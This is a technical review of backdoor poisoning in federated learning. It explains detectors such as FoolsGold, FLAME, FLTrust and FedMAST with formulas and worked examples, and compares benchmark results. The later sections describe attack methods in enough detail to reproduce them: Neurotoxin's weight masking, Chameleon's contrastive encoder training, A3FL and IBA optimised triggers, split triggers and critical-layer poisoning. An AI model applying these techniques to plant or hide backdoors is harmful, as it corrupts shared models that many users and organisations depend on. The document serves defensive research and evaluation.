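A low attack success rate (ASR) alone does not prove that a detector works, because rejecting most updates, honest ones included, can also lower it. *Your Privacy My Cloak* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checks for this by comparing the share of malicious updates that survive filtering with the share of honest updates that do. *FedSurrogate* (Abacha, Teo and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of a detector called Snowball that caught every malicious client on CIFAR-10 but also rejected 87.6% of the honest ones. Average accuracy fell to 54.9%, compared with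 90.1% for plain averaging.

### FoolsGold: updates that are too alike

One attacker can join a federation under many false identities, called sybils. In *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning*, Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh (2018) gave each of ten honest clients the images of one digit and added two sybils that labelled ones as sevens. The trained model read 96.2% of ones as sevens. Defences that need an honest majority fail if the attacker can keep adding clients, so Fung and colleagues designed FoolsGold, which does not need one. It assumes that sybils share a goal and therefore send more similar updates than honest clients do.

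The server adds up all the updates that each client $i$ has sent so far and computes the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every pair of sums. Let $v_i$ be client $i$'s highest similarity to any other client. An honest client may happen to resemble a sybil, so whenever $v_j > v_i$, the server multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$. It then gives each client the weight $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, divides all the weights by the largest one, and applies

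$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. With $\kappa = 1$, as in the experiments, a client whose weight was below 0.38 before this step gets a weight of 0, and one whose weight was above 0.62 gets a weight of 1. The server then multiplies each update by its weight and adds the result to the global model.

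Suppose two sybils have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.3 to the only honest client. The correction lowers the honest client's similarity to 0.3 × 0.3/0.95 = 0.095, so its weight is 0.905, while each sybil's weight is 0.05. Dividing each weight by the largest gives 1 for the honest client and 0.055 for each sybil, and the last step turns these into 1 and 0.

FoolsGold blocked an attack by 990 sybils in a system with ten honest clients. An attack by five sybils succeeded on fewer than 1% of the targeted images, whether or not the clients' data overlapped. Most of these attacks relabelled a whole class of images instead of using a trigger.

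A lone attacker defeats FoolsGold because no other client sends similar updates. FoolsGold also doesn't limit the length of updates, and Dao and colleagues found that scaled single-round attacks succeeded completely against it. Two sybils can hide their similarity if one adds random noise to its update and the other subtracts the same noise, which makes the updates look different without changing their sum. Fung and colleagues counter this by comparing only the weights that most affect the model's output. They concede that sybils can still succeed by sending poisoned updates only when their similarity is low enough, though at the strictest threshold they discuss, the attacker needed at least ten sybils for each honest client with data from the targeted class.

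When honest clients hold overlapping data, malicious updates may not be noticeably more similar to one another than honest ones are. Abacha and colleagues found that on clothing images, FoolsGold flagged about 32% of malicious clients and 27% of honest ones, hardly better than chance.

### FLAME: updates far from the majority

*FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) assumes that honest clients are the majority and resemble one another. It uses clustering to remove updates that point in unusual directions. Clustering is not expected to catch every malicious update, so *FLAME* also clips long updates and adds noise meant to erase what remains of the backdoor.

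Let $w$ be the current global model and $W_1, \dots, W_n$ the models that the clients return. In each round, the server does the following:

1. It computes the cosine distance between every pair of models, $c_{ij} = 1 - \dfrac{W_i \cdot W_j}{\lVert W_i \rVert\,\lVert W_j \rVert}$.
2. It runs HDBSCAN, a clustering method that groups points in dense regions and labels the rest as outliers. The minimum cluster size is $n/2 + 1$, so there can be only one cluster. The server keeps its $L$ members and discards the outliers.
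3. It measures the length of every update, $e_i = \lVert W_i - w \rVert$, including the discarded ones, and takes the median $S$.
4. It clips each accepted client's update to a maximum length of $S$.
5. It averages the $L$ clipped models with equal weights.
6. It adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma = \lambda S$ to every weight, where $\lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}$ and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are the parameters of differential privacy.

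Suppose eight honest updates have lengths between 0.8 and 1.3, and two attackers send updates of lengths 1.2 and 10. Clustering removes the shorter malicious update because it points in an unusual direction, but keeps the longer one because it points the same way as the honest updates. If the median length is 1.05, clipping to the median shortens the remaining malicious update by a factor of 9.5, and it becomes one of nine updates in the average.

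Nguyen and colleagues argue that scaling an update does not affect the clustering because it leaves the update's angle unchanged. This is true, but their algorithm compares whole models, not updates. If the global model is (10, 0) and the update is (0, 1), the new model points about 6° away from the old one. Scaling the update by ten raises this to 45°, which makes the attacker easier to find.

FLAME reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of constrain-and-scale attacks to 0% on CIFAR-10, Reddit posts and traffic from household devices, with accuracy at most 0.4 percentage points below that of an unattacked model. Against an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, it reduced the ASR from 42.8% to 4.0% but also lowered accuracy from 84.3% to 79.3%.

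On the device traffic, with 40 of 100 clients malicious, noise alone removed the backdoor only at a standard deviation of 0.10, which lowered accuracy to 54.2%. After clustering and clipping, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 was enough to remove it, and accuracy was 100%.

In another test, 80 of 200 clients were malicious and each poisoned a random 5% to 20% of its data, which left no clear separation between malicious and honest models. Clustering alone left the ASR at 100%. The paper's "true positive rate", which other authors call precision, was 0%, so every discarded update was honest. Together with the other reported rate, this implies that the server accepted all 80 malicious updates and only about 40 of the 120 honest ones. With all of FLAME's steps, the server removed only about 5 malicious updates and more than 80 honest ones, yet the ASR was 0%, so clipping and noise must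 have stopped the attack almost by themselves.

The paper also contains a theorem that enough noise makes a model free of backdoors, but the evidence for FLAME comes from its experiments. The proof covers linear models and estimates the required noise from the clipping bound $S$, so it does not establish the claim for neural networks. The noise would also be impractically large at ordinary privacy levels. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, $\lambda$ is about 4.8, so the noise added to each weight has a standard deviation of about $4.8S$. In a model with a million weights, an update of length $S$ changes a typical weight by $S/1000$, which makes the noise nearly 5,000 times as large as the update.

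FLAME fails once malicious clients form a majority of the round, because they then make up most of the cluster. It can also reject many honest clients when those clients differ from one another. With 4 attackers among 20 clients, Abacha and colleagues found that FLAME caught nearly all the attackers but rejected about 32% of honest clients on all four of their data sets. A cluster of the minimum size, 11, would give almost the same rate, since it would leave out 5 of the 16 honest clients. FLAME's average accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes, was 56.8%, compared with 69.8% for plain averaging.

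### FreqFed and MESAS: other measurements of the same updates

Clustering can use features other than the angles between models. In FreqFed, the server treats each model's weights as a signal and applies a discrete cosine transform, which expresses the signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies. The server then clusters the clients by their low-frequency components with HDBSCAN and averages the models in the largest cluster. The assumption is that training on a backdoor detectably changes these components.

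The order of a network's weights is largely arbitrary, since swapping two hidden units together with their connections changes the frequencies but not the network's outputs. The server can still compare clients because they all list their weights in the same order, but there is no general reason for a backdoor to appear at low frequencies. Choosing the largest cluster would also be wrong if most clients were malicious or if honest clients were scattered over several clusters.

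MESAS combines six statistics, including Euclidean and cosine distance, so an attacker who controls one of them may still be detected by another. It fails if the attacker can keep all six within the range of honest updates. Li and colleagues found that noise added for differential privacy can hide malicious updates from MESAS, FreqFed and FLAME.

### FLTrust and AlignIns: comparison with a reference

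With FLTrust, the server holds a small clean data set and trains on it in each round to produce its own update, $\Delta_0$. It gives every client a trust score equal to the cosine similarity between the client's update and $\Delta_0$, or zero if the similarity is negative:

$$t_i = \max\left(0, \frac{\Delta_i \cdot \Delta_0}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert\,\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}\right)$$

The server then rescales every update to the length of $\Delta_0$ and takes the average weighted by trust:

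$$w^{\text{next}} = w + \frac{1}{\sum_i t_i}\sum_i t_i\,\frac{\lVert \Delta_0 \rVert}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}\,\Delta_i$$

If three clients' updates have similarities of 0.5, 0.4 and −0.2 to the server's reference update, their shares of the average are 5/9, 4/9 and 0. A client can't gain influence by scaling its update, and the defense doesn't need an honest majority because the reference comes from the server.

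The clean data must represent the clients' data. An honest client with a rare kind of example may send an update perpendicular to $\Delta_0$ and receive no weight. An attacker can also mix the backdoor with honest training. An update with a similarity of 0.4 still has a component perpendicular to $\Delta_0$ that is 92% as long as the whole update, and the score does not measure what this component does. The clean data contain no triggers, so the server has no example of the backdoor to compare the update with.

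AlignIns needs no clean data. The server measures how closely each update's direction matches that of the current global model. It also takes the update's largest entries and calculates the percentage that have the same sign as the majority of clients' entries for the same weights. If the majority signs for four such entries are +, +, − and +, an update with four positive entries scores 75%. The server discards updates that lie far from the median on either measure.

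This relies on honest updates agreeing. When Abacha and colleagues shuffled CIFAR-10 evenly among the clients, AlignIns held the average ASR to 0.3%, but when the clients' data differed, the ASR was 60.7%. On CIFAR-100 the ASR was only 0.2% even with differing data, so heterogeneity does not always defeat the method. An attack that aligns each layer of the malicious update with honest updates defeats it more reliably. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, 2026) reports that under this attack, AlignIns accepted 54% of malicious updates, rejected 65% of honest ones and left the ASR at 100%.

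### DeepSight and BackdoorIndicator: what a model has learned

DeepSight estimates what data each client trained on. A network's last layer has a set of weights for each class, and training on one class mostly changes that class's weights. The server measures how the change is divided among the classes, and compares each returned model's predictions on probe inputs with the global model's. It clusters clients with similar results, removes clusters that contain many suspicious models, and then clips the remaining updates.

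This approach assumes that an attacker's data are less varied than an honest client's, because many of the attacker's examples carry the target label. An attacker who poisons only a small part of a varied data set may therefore look normal. Honest clients can also look suspicious, such as those in the first FedAvg experiments that held images of only two digits. Clustering partly protects such clients, but only if they resemble others that the server does not suspect.

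BackdoorIndicator tests for backdoors more directly. Before sending out the global model, the server trains it on a small extra task, using images from outside the model's normal subject matter with labels the server chooses. Ordinary local training tends to erase what the model learned from this task, but training a backdoor towards one of the same labels tends to preserve it, because the backdoor and the extra task both teach the model to give that label to unusual inputs. The server therefore flags returned models that still do well on the extra task.

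The test fails if honest training also preserves the task, or if the attacker's trigger resembles normal images of the target class so closely that the two tasks do not reinforce each other. Against four of five attacks, Dao and colleagues measured recall above 93% but precision of only about 13%. Roughly 15% of the updates in those rounds were malicious, so flagging every update would have done about as well.

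A few other designs leave the judgement to clients, who test the models on their own data and vote.

### FLDetector: consistency over time

With FLDetector, the server predicts each client's next update from its previous one. If the client's data stay the same, its update should change only because the global model has moved. The prediction is

$$\hat\Delta_i^{\,t} = \Delta_i^{\,t-1} + H_t\,(w_t - w_{t-1})$$

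where $H_t$ is an estimate, based on recent rounds, of how updates change as the model moves. The server averages each client's prediction errors over several rounds. If the errors fall into two distinct groups, it removes the clients with the larger errors.

A malicious client can also send consistent updates, however. Suppose a model has one weight, $w$, and each client sends the slope of its loss as its update. An honest client with the loss $(w-2)^2/2$ sends −2 when $w = 0$ and −1.5 when $w = 0.5$. A malicious client whose fixed, poisoned data give it the loss $(w-5)^2/2$ sends −5 and then −4.5. With $H_t = 1$, the server predicts both second updates exactly. FLDetector can catch a client that switches between honest and malicious training or makes up its updates, but a client that trains steadily on the same poisoned data may go undetected. The method also doesn't work for phones that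 take part only once.

### FedSurrogate: inspecting a few layers

A small backdoor signal is easier to miss when the server measures distances across millions of weights. Abacha and colleagues' FedSurrogate therefore clusters clients using only a few layers. The server computes the average cosine distance between all pairs of clients' updates in each layer, then selects the five layers where this average is highest. It runs HDBSCAN on these layers and treats clients outside the majority cluster as suspects.

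A second stage corrects both kinds of mistake. The server scores how well each client's model aligns with the average direction of training, and averages the score over rounds so that one unusual round does less harm to an honest client. It then expels outliers from the trusted group and returns some suspects to it. The paper is inconsistent about which suspects to return, because its text describes honest clients as scoring high but its algorithm returns suspects with low scores. The cutoff is the suspects' median score, capped at 0.4. Without the cap, the server would return at least half of the suspects even if all of them were malicious.

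Finally, the server replaces the five selected layers of each remaining suspect with those of the most similar trusted client and keeps the suspect's other layers. Trusted clients have a weight of 1 in the average, rescued clients 0.7 and repaired suspects 0.3. The algorithm does not clip updates, so a suspect could in principle still send very large changes in the layers that the server does not replace.

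The table gives CIFAR-10 results for an ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger, where 4 of the 20 clients were malicious and data differed between clients.

| Method | Recall | False-positive rate | Main-task accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | – | – | 90.3% | 99.8% |
| FoolsGold | 62.0% | 42.1% | 87.3% | 70.4% |
| FLAME | 99.8% | 31.9% | 83.2% | 1.9% |
| AlignIns | 33.5% | 40.3% | 87.8% | 87.8% |
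| FedSurrogate | 99.8% | 9.1% | 87.9% | 1.6% |

FedSurrogate stopped the backdoor about as well as FLAME did, with accuracy 4.7 points higher. An attack that poisoned only the layers most important to the backdoor raised FedSurrogate's false-positive rate to 16.4%, but the attack success rate (ASR) stayed at 1.1%. The method failed before attackers reached a majority, with the ASR rising from 15.3% when 40% of clients were malicious to 74.9% at 45%.

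### FedMAST: many measurements and a memory

Subramanian and colleagues assume that an attacker who suppresses one sign of a backdoor will usually reveal another. With FedMAST, the server measures 22 features of each update, such as its length, its direction and the share of the change in the last layer. It converts each feature $x$ to a score based on the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the typical distance from the median:

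$$z = \frac{x - \text{median}}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}$$

For example, if five clients have values of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 2.0, the median is 1.2, the MAD is 0.1, and the last client's score is 5.4.

The server checks each update for features that are unusual within the round, features that are unusual compared with accepted updates from earlier rounds, and unusual pairs of features. One pair is the update's distance from past updates and the size of its change in a late layer, since an attacker might keep the distance small by concentrating the backdoor in that layer. If both score 2.5, the combined score is $\sqrt{2.5^2 + 2.5^2} \approx 3.5$. The server normally rejects a client that exceeds the threshold in at least two of the three checks.

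A separate test sums small changes in the structure of each client's weight matrices over time, keeping their sign so that steady drift in one direction accumulates. If the server flags a round as possibly compromised, it takes the median of the accepted updates instead of their average and leaves the round out of its history.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with ten clients per round, one to four of them malicious, FedMAST held the ASR to between 0.9% and 2.6% against six attacks. The ASR of the layer-aligned attack that defeated AlignIns was 1.6%, but it rose to 24.1% when Subramanian and colleagues removed the test for drift. An attack they built to imitate honest updates on many of FedMAST's measurements reached only 1.0%. They did not test an attacker who optimises directly against the drift score, or one who returns under a new identity to erase their record.

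The main tests began with a record of 50 rounds without an attack, which a real server may not have. When the server had no record and a scaling attack started in the first round, the ASR was about 20% for the first two rounds. From the third round on, the server rejected every malicious update.

### Honest clients who are repeatedly rejected

FedMAST rejected between 4% and 24% of honest updates, depending on the attack, and it rejected some honest clients far more often than others. Across the six experiments, it rejected updates from five sets of client data 69.2% of the time, compared with 13.5% for all honest clients. In the test with the layer-aligned attack and more uneven data, it rejected five honest clients 83% of the time and the others 19%. The mix of labels in these five clients' data was close to the average, so an operator could not have identified them by counting labels.

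Overall accuracy hardly changed in that test, falling from 95.7% to 95.3%. But this average can hide a serious loss for the people whose data the server keeps rejecting, as with the hospitals that lost influence under the median. A detector that accumulates evidence over rounds could make this worse for an honest client that consistently differs from the others. Subramanian and colleagues suggest calibrating the thresholds for each client, but this would also give a patient attacker a chance to make its behaviour look normal.

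## Later attacks and how the defences fare in common tests

In early attacks, honest training erased the backdoor once the attacker left, and the server could often identify malicious updates by comparing them with the others. Later attacks address one or both of these weaknesses. Their designers usually tested them against a few defences under settings they chose, so the most useful evidence comes from test suites that run many attacks and defences under the same conditions.

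### Backdoors that outlast the attacker

Neurotoxin, the attack that Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022, avoids the weights that honest clients are about to change. Most of the length of an honest update lies in a small share of its weights, and these stay roughly the same from one round to the next. The attacker looks at the previous round's combined update $g^{\text{prev}}$, finds the $k$% of weights that changed most, and sets its own gradient to zero for those weights in every training step:

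$$g_j \leftarrow 0 \quad \text{for every weight } j \in \text{top}_k(g^{\text{prev}})$$

Suppose the last combined update changed four weights by 0.90, −0.40, 0.02 and 0.01. The first two account for more than 99% of its squared length. With $k$ = 50%, the attacker avoids changing those two and trains the backdoor into the other two. In practice $k$ has to be small (1% in one image experiment), because blocking more weights makes the backdoor harder to learn.

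On Reddit posts, the Neurotoxin version stayed above 50% ASR for 67 rounds of honest training, compared with 11 for the ordinary backdoor. The gain was largest for common trigger words, whose weights honest clients change constantly. A backdoor triggered by one common word lasted 32 rounds without Neurotoxin and 122 with it. Weak noise shortened Neurotoxin's lifespan from 70 rounds to 41, proportionally more than it shortened the ordinary attack's, which fell from 17 to 13. Zhang and colleagues explain that noise disturbs all weights equally, including those that honest clients change little, which Neurotoxin uses. A server can also apply only the largest entries of the combined update, which Neurotoxin avoids. This weakened the attack on Reddit but did not stop it.

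*Chameleon* makes the backdoor last by changing which images the network represents as similar. The attacker splits the network into an encoder, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. The attacker first trains the encoder on clean and poisoned images with a contrastive loss, which is low when images with the same label have similar features and images with different labels have dissimilar ones. Because the poisoned images carry the target label, this training moves their features towards those of genuine images of the target class. The attacker then trains the classifier. Honest clients who later train on genuine images of that class help to preserve the backdoor.

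Neurotoxin and Chameleon work less well when malicious clients have different data. Dao and colleagues point out that the original tests gave all malicious clients the same data set. With separate data sets, each malicious client avoids different weights in Neurotoxin and learns different features in Chameleon. Together they then change more of the weights that honest clients use, so the backdoor fades from the model sooner.

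### Triggers fitted to the current model

A fixed patch means nothing to a model until poisoned training gives it a meaning, and honest training can take that meaning away again. Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues note that fixed triggers often fail for this reason as the global model changes. Two attacks from 2023, A3FL and IBA, instead search for a trigger that the current model already tends to misread. In simplified form, the attacker looks for

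$$\delta^\star = \arg\min_{\delta} \sum_{x \in D_m} \ell\big(f_w(x \oplus \delta),\, \tau\big)$$

where $D_m$ contains the attacker's images, $x \oplus \delta$ is an image with the trigger $\delta$ added, $f_w$ is the global model, and the loss $\ell$ is small when the model answers with the target label $\tau$.

In A3FL, one malicious client optimises a small patch and shares it with the others. In IBA, the attacker trains a second network to generate the change to each image. The malicious clients have to communicate during training to keep their triggers consistent. IBA also keeps training its generator until the trigger works well enough locally, which could make a client miss the server's deadline.

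Dao and colleagues found that these triggers reached an attack success rate of up to 60% on CIFAR-10 before the attacker had sent any poisoned updates. To that extent the triggers are adversarial examples. They exploit mistakes the model makes even without poisoning, so a server cannot remove those mistakes by rejecting malicious updates.

### Critical layers and split triggers

Other attacks make each malicious update harder to notice. Some layers of a network matter much more to a backdoor than others, so an attacker can find these critical layers and poison only them. The rest of the update looks benign, and the poisoning barely changes a distance measured over all the weights. 3DFed, another attack from 2023, adds noise to malicious updates and submits decoy models to mislead the server's detector.

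The distributed backdoor attack (DBA), published in 2020, divides the trigger among several malicious clients. For example, if the trigger consists of four short bars, each of four clients poisons its images with only one bar, and the attacker later shows the finished model an image with all four. The original paper reported that this made the backdoor stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect than when a single attacker used the whole trigger.

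### Fourteen rules against the same attacks

BackFed, the test suite of Dao and colleagues, includes most of these attacks. Its main experiments use CIFAR-10 and 100 clients whose data differ. Ten of the clients are malicious, and ten clients are selected at random for each round, so a round contains one attacker on average and about a third of rounds contain none. The malicious clients poison 20 of every 64 training images and don't scale their updates. They begin after 2,000 rounds of clean training and another 300 in which the model adjusts to the defence. The attack lasts 300 rounds, and 300 rounds of honest training follow.

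The table gives the ASR as a percentage, averaged over the last 30 attack rounds. In the last column, the malicious clients attack in only one round, with scaled updates and the fixed trigger. Dao and colleagues did not report this test for the detectors in the lower half. RFLBAT is another detector that clusters updates.

| Defence | Fixed patch | Split trigger (DBA) | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA | Fixed patch, single-shot |
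|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 37.8 | 46.6 | 96.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 9.5 | 46.8 | 90.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Median | 59.5 | 16.2 | 50.7 | 98.9 | 100.0 | 49.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 42.3 | 57.3 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.8 |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0 | 61.6 | 54.0 | 99.4 | 100.0 | 23.3 |
| Krum | 5.1 | 1.8 | 32.5 | 31.9 | 100.0 | 75.8 |
| FoolsGold | 86.5 | 22.6 | 14.5 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
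| Robust learning rate (RLR) | 11.3 | 23.4 | 2.8 | 64.5 | 60.8 | 0.0 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 49.6 | 58.0 | 99.6 | 100.0 | – |
| DeepSight | 68.2 | 24.3 | 49.7 | 96.9 | 100.0 | – |
| RFLBAT | 39.0 | 16.7 | 46.9 | 93.8 | 100.0 | – |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 3.4 | 35.4 | 60.5 | 100.0 | – |
| BackdoorIndicator | 81.6 | 2.1 | 24.4 | 17.2 | 100.0 | – |
| FLDetector | 51.9 | 30.4 | 41.9 | 93.5 | 100.0 | – |

Clipping reduced the success rate of the single-shot attack from 99.4% to 0%, but that of the repeated attack, whose updates are of ordinary length, only from 58.2% to 48.9%. The gap was larger with the trimmed mean, where the single-shot attack succeeded 0.8% of the time and the repeated attack 82.6%.

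The fixed patch had a clearly higher ASR under six of the defences than under plain averaging. One likely reason is that these defences discarded or discounted honest updates, which gave the remaining malicious ones more weight. FLAME's results fit this explanation. In rounds with an attacker, it caught 11.5% of the malicious updates, and only 4.1% of the updates it rejected were malicious.

A high ASR during the attack did not always mean a lasting backdoor. Under plain averaging, the fixed patch's ASR stayed above 50% for 263 rounds after the attackers stopped. Under the median, its ASR was similar during the attack, but the backdoor lasted only six rounds. The A3FL backdoor lasted 92 rounds under the median, and IBA's lasted until training ended.

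### What stopped A3FL and IBA

IBA's average ASR was 100% against every defence except the robust learning rate, which reduced it to 60.8%. Under this rule, all five attacks still reached 100% at some point, including the fixed patch, which averaged only 11.3% over the last 30 attack rounds. The low averages therefore mean that the model learned the backdoor and then lost it.

The rule also lowered accuracy when there was no attack. In tests that the paper reports beside its handwriting results, models trained from scratch with the rule reached 27.9% accuracy, compared with 74.8% for plain averaging and 73.3% for clipping. Dao and colleagues write that the rule completely defended against A3FL on handwriting, where the ASR was 0.2%. A low ASR means less if the rule also prevents the model from learning its main task, though the attack tests began with an already trained model.

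Their conclusion that A3FL and IBA defeated every detector and reduced precision and recall to ineffective levels is too pessimistic about precision and recall. Multi-Krum had a precision and recall of 81.8% against IBA when the server supplied the exact number of malicious updates in each round, though the ASR was still 100%. At that recall, about 55 malicious updates would have got through over 300 rounds with an average of one per round.

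In a more extreme example, BackdoorIndicator caught 99.3% of the malicious updates in the IBA test, so only about two would have reached the average, yet the ASR was again 100%. This fits the finding that optimised triggers already worked on an unpoisoned model, and is hard to explain as a failure to detect poisoning.

BackdoorIndicator had the best result against A3FL, holding the attack success rate (ASR) to 17.2%, but it did so by rejecting nearly all updates. In rounds without an attacker, it flagged 99.1% of honest updates, a figure the paper gives with its handwriting results. Multi-Krum had no false alarms in such rounds, but only because it was configured for zero attackers, and a real server would not know that there were none.

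The ranking of detectors also depends on the data. Dao and colleagues call Multi-Krum the best detector, and on CIFAR-10 it was, catching 83.0% of the fixed-patch updates against DeepSight's 10.4%. But on handwritten characters from 3,550 writers, DeepSight caught 93.7% and Multi-Krum 26.3%. The ranking of attacks changed too. Under plain averaging on the handwriting data, A3FL reached only 60.1%, while the edge-case attack reached 91.6%, up from 46.6% on CIFAR-10. Krum held the fixed patch to 0.2% on the handwriting data, but the edge-case attack still reached 96.5%.

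### Errors in published attack code

Some of the difference between BackFed's results and those in the original papers comes from mistakes in the original code. Most attack implementations that Dao and colleagues examined add the trigger after the program has rescaled (normalised) the image's pixel values for the network. In practice, an attacker can only change the image before that step. A3FL's official code also lets triggered pixels take values between −2 and 2, although valid inputs lie between 0 and 1. Correcting this made the attack considerably weaker, though it still reached 96.9% under plain averaging in BackFed's tests.

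The 3DFed code included a version of DeepSight that miscalculated distances between clusters, which made DeepSight look worse at finding malicious updates. The Neurotoxin experiments used the same poisoned data for training and testing, so their attack success rate partly measures memorisation. They also relabelled images from a single class, which is easier than making a trigger work on images of every class.

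Researchers also make different choices about how unevenly to divide the data, whether to give more weight to clients with more examples, and whether attackers appear once, at fixed intervals or at random. Dao and colleagues concede that their own implementations may also contain errors.

### Extra attackers or split triggers

BackFed found DBA weaker than a fixed patch, contrary to the original claim. With the same number of trigger pixels, DBA's split trigger reached 37.8% under plain averaging, compared with 58.2% for the fixed patch. The original experiments had made all the attackers take part in the same rounds. When Dao and colleagues restored that condition, DBA became stronger and lasted longer.

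*SoK*, a review by Lian, Zeng and Wang whose literature search ended on 5 November 2026, gives a fuller explanation. The original comparison was between four attackers, each using one piece of the trigger, and one attacker using the whole trigger. Four attackers also send more poisoned updates, so the comparison changed both the trigger and the number of poisoned updates. None of the 19 studies in the review compared attackers using a split trigger with the same number of attackers each using the whole trigger.

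Lian and colleagues ran that comparison in 875 training runs on image data. Most runs used 100 clients, four of them malicious, and selected ten clients at random in each of 200 rounds. Within each matched set, the runs used the same data and client selection. One set-up had a single attacker with the whole trigger, another had four attackers with the whole trigger, and a third had four attackers with a quarter each.

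Using several attackers instead of one raised the attack success rate (ASR) in every run, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the data, the network and the number of attackers. When the whole and split triggers were tuned equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the ASR by between −16.5 and +18.5 points. Before the tuning was equalised, splitting had appeared to lower the ASR by up to 56.1 points on small networks, because Lian and colleagues had chosen the length of the attackers' local training to suit the whole trigger.

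They also repeated DBA's single-shot test, in which the attackers send scaled updates one after another. After 100 rounds of honest training, four attackers with pieces of the trigger retained 8.5 points more ASR than one attacker who had injected the backdoor once, which reproduces the published advantage. But four attackers with the whole trigger retained 22.8 points more. One attacker who injected it four times came within 6.1 points of the four with the whole trigger, so most of DBA's advantage comes from the number of injections.

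Splitting the trigger did help when the pieces were far apart. In DBA's usual layout the bars are close together, and on CIFAR-10 the split version was 9.6 points behind the whole trigger after 100 honest rounds. With the same bars in the four corners of the image, it was 16.6 points ahead. The cause is uncertain because the corner layout changed both the distance between the pieces and their position. These supplementary tests also used only five matched runs each.

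A model trained on pieces of the trigger also behaves differently from what DBA's designers described, because a single piece can activate the backdoor. The most effective single piece typically achieved 86% of the whole trigger's ASR, compared with 19% in models trained on the whole trigger. A defender who tests only the complete trigger could miss a piece that still works. None of 15 defence and attack papers that used DBA as a test case had checked for this.

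Splitting the trigger did not help updates get past the server. On CIFAR-10, the whole trigger succeeded 9.4% of the time against Multi-Krum, and the split trigger 3.0%. The rates were 27.7% and 8.8% against FLAME, and 20.6% and 6.6% against FLTrust. Clipping with noise was weak against both triggers, which succeeded 71.5% and 60.7% of the time.

### FLPoison's more favourable results

A 2025 benchmark with the same main title, *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), covers more defences but older attacks. Its test suite, FLPoison, runs 15 attacks against 17 defences on two data sets, with two training algorithms and with even and uneven data, for a total of 2,040 combinations. Every client takes part in every round. Seven of the attacks are meant to produce particular wrong answers. These include a fixed patch, DBA, edge-case images, model replacement and Neurotoxin, but not A3FL,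 IBA or Chameleon.

The next table shows its CIFAR-10 averages over those seven attacks alongside two results for whole fixed triggers, from BackFed and the split-trigger study. All figures are ASRs in per cent.

| Defence | BackFed | FLPoison | Split-trigger study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 58.2 | 57.9 | – |
| Norm clipping | 48.9 | 54.5 | 71.5 (with noise) |
| Median | 59.5 | 54.5 | – |
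| Trimmed mean | 82.6 | 62.2 | – |
| Geometric median (RFA) | 81.0 | 51.7 | – |
| Krum | 5.1 | 9.0 | – |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2 | 8.6 | 9.4 |
| FLTrust | – | 46.3 | 20.6 |
| FLAME | 84.2 | 17.9 | 27.7 |

Across tests with different settings, clipping, the median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median do little against attackers who repeatedly send ordinary-sized updates. Krum and Multi-Krum do much better against older attacks with fixed triggers. FLPoison's averages make the defences look somewhat better than they are, however, because two of the seven attacks barely worked on CIFAR-10. Label flipping averaged 9.1% across the defences and the alternating attack of Bhagoji and colleagues 5.1%, while the simple fixed patch averaged 74.2%.

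Neurotoxin averaged only 25.5%. Lian and colleagues' version also did worse than an ordinary single attacker, though they say it may have been less well tuned than the original. An attack designed for durability can therefore be a poor choice when the attacker is present throughout.

Findings differ most on FLAME. The FLPoison review recommends it as one of the most reliable defences. It rejected 78% of malicious updates that carried the whole trigger in the split-trigger study, but only 11.5% of malicious updates in BackFed. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap. BackFed's attackers start from a model that has already converged, when honest and malicious updates may be harder to tell apart. They also poison 20 images in each batch of 64, compared with five in the split-trigger study.

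Coding details could matter as much. Lian and colleagues first ran their defences on the running averages that a network keeps for normalisation as well as on its weights. This broke their CIFAR-10 defence tests, so they corrected the code and repeated them. FLAME's result in any one benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform elsewhere. A defence can do worse still against an attacker who knows how it works. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning* (2024), Yang, Li and colleagues defeated FLAME with updates fitted to its clipping and clustering. They also defeated FLDetector, using a general attack that does not depend on knowing the server's rule.

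### How many clients an attacker could control

BackFed's attackers control 10% of clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues think a data poisoner could reach at most 0.1% of phones, and a model poisoner at most 0.01%. In BackFed's 300 attack rounds, the server receives 3,000 updates, about 300 of them malicious. If 0.1% of a large population were malicious, about three of those 3,000 updates would come from attackers. At 0.01%, the chance of receiving even one malicious update would be 26%.

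They justify the low limits mainly by the cost of an attack. An attacker who wants to edit updates has to buy phones for about $25 each and break into them, rent a network of compromised phones, or take over a popular app. For a keyboard with a billion installations, 0.01% is 100,000 phones, or $2.5 million for the hardware alone. A quarter of the installations would cost over $6 billion. The attacker also has to avoid malware scanners and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. They argue that a team able to do all this would earn more from stolen passwords or bank fraud. An insider at the app's maker might reach a tenth of all phones, but would probably also control the server, in which case no defence on the server would help.

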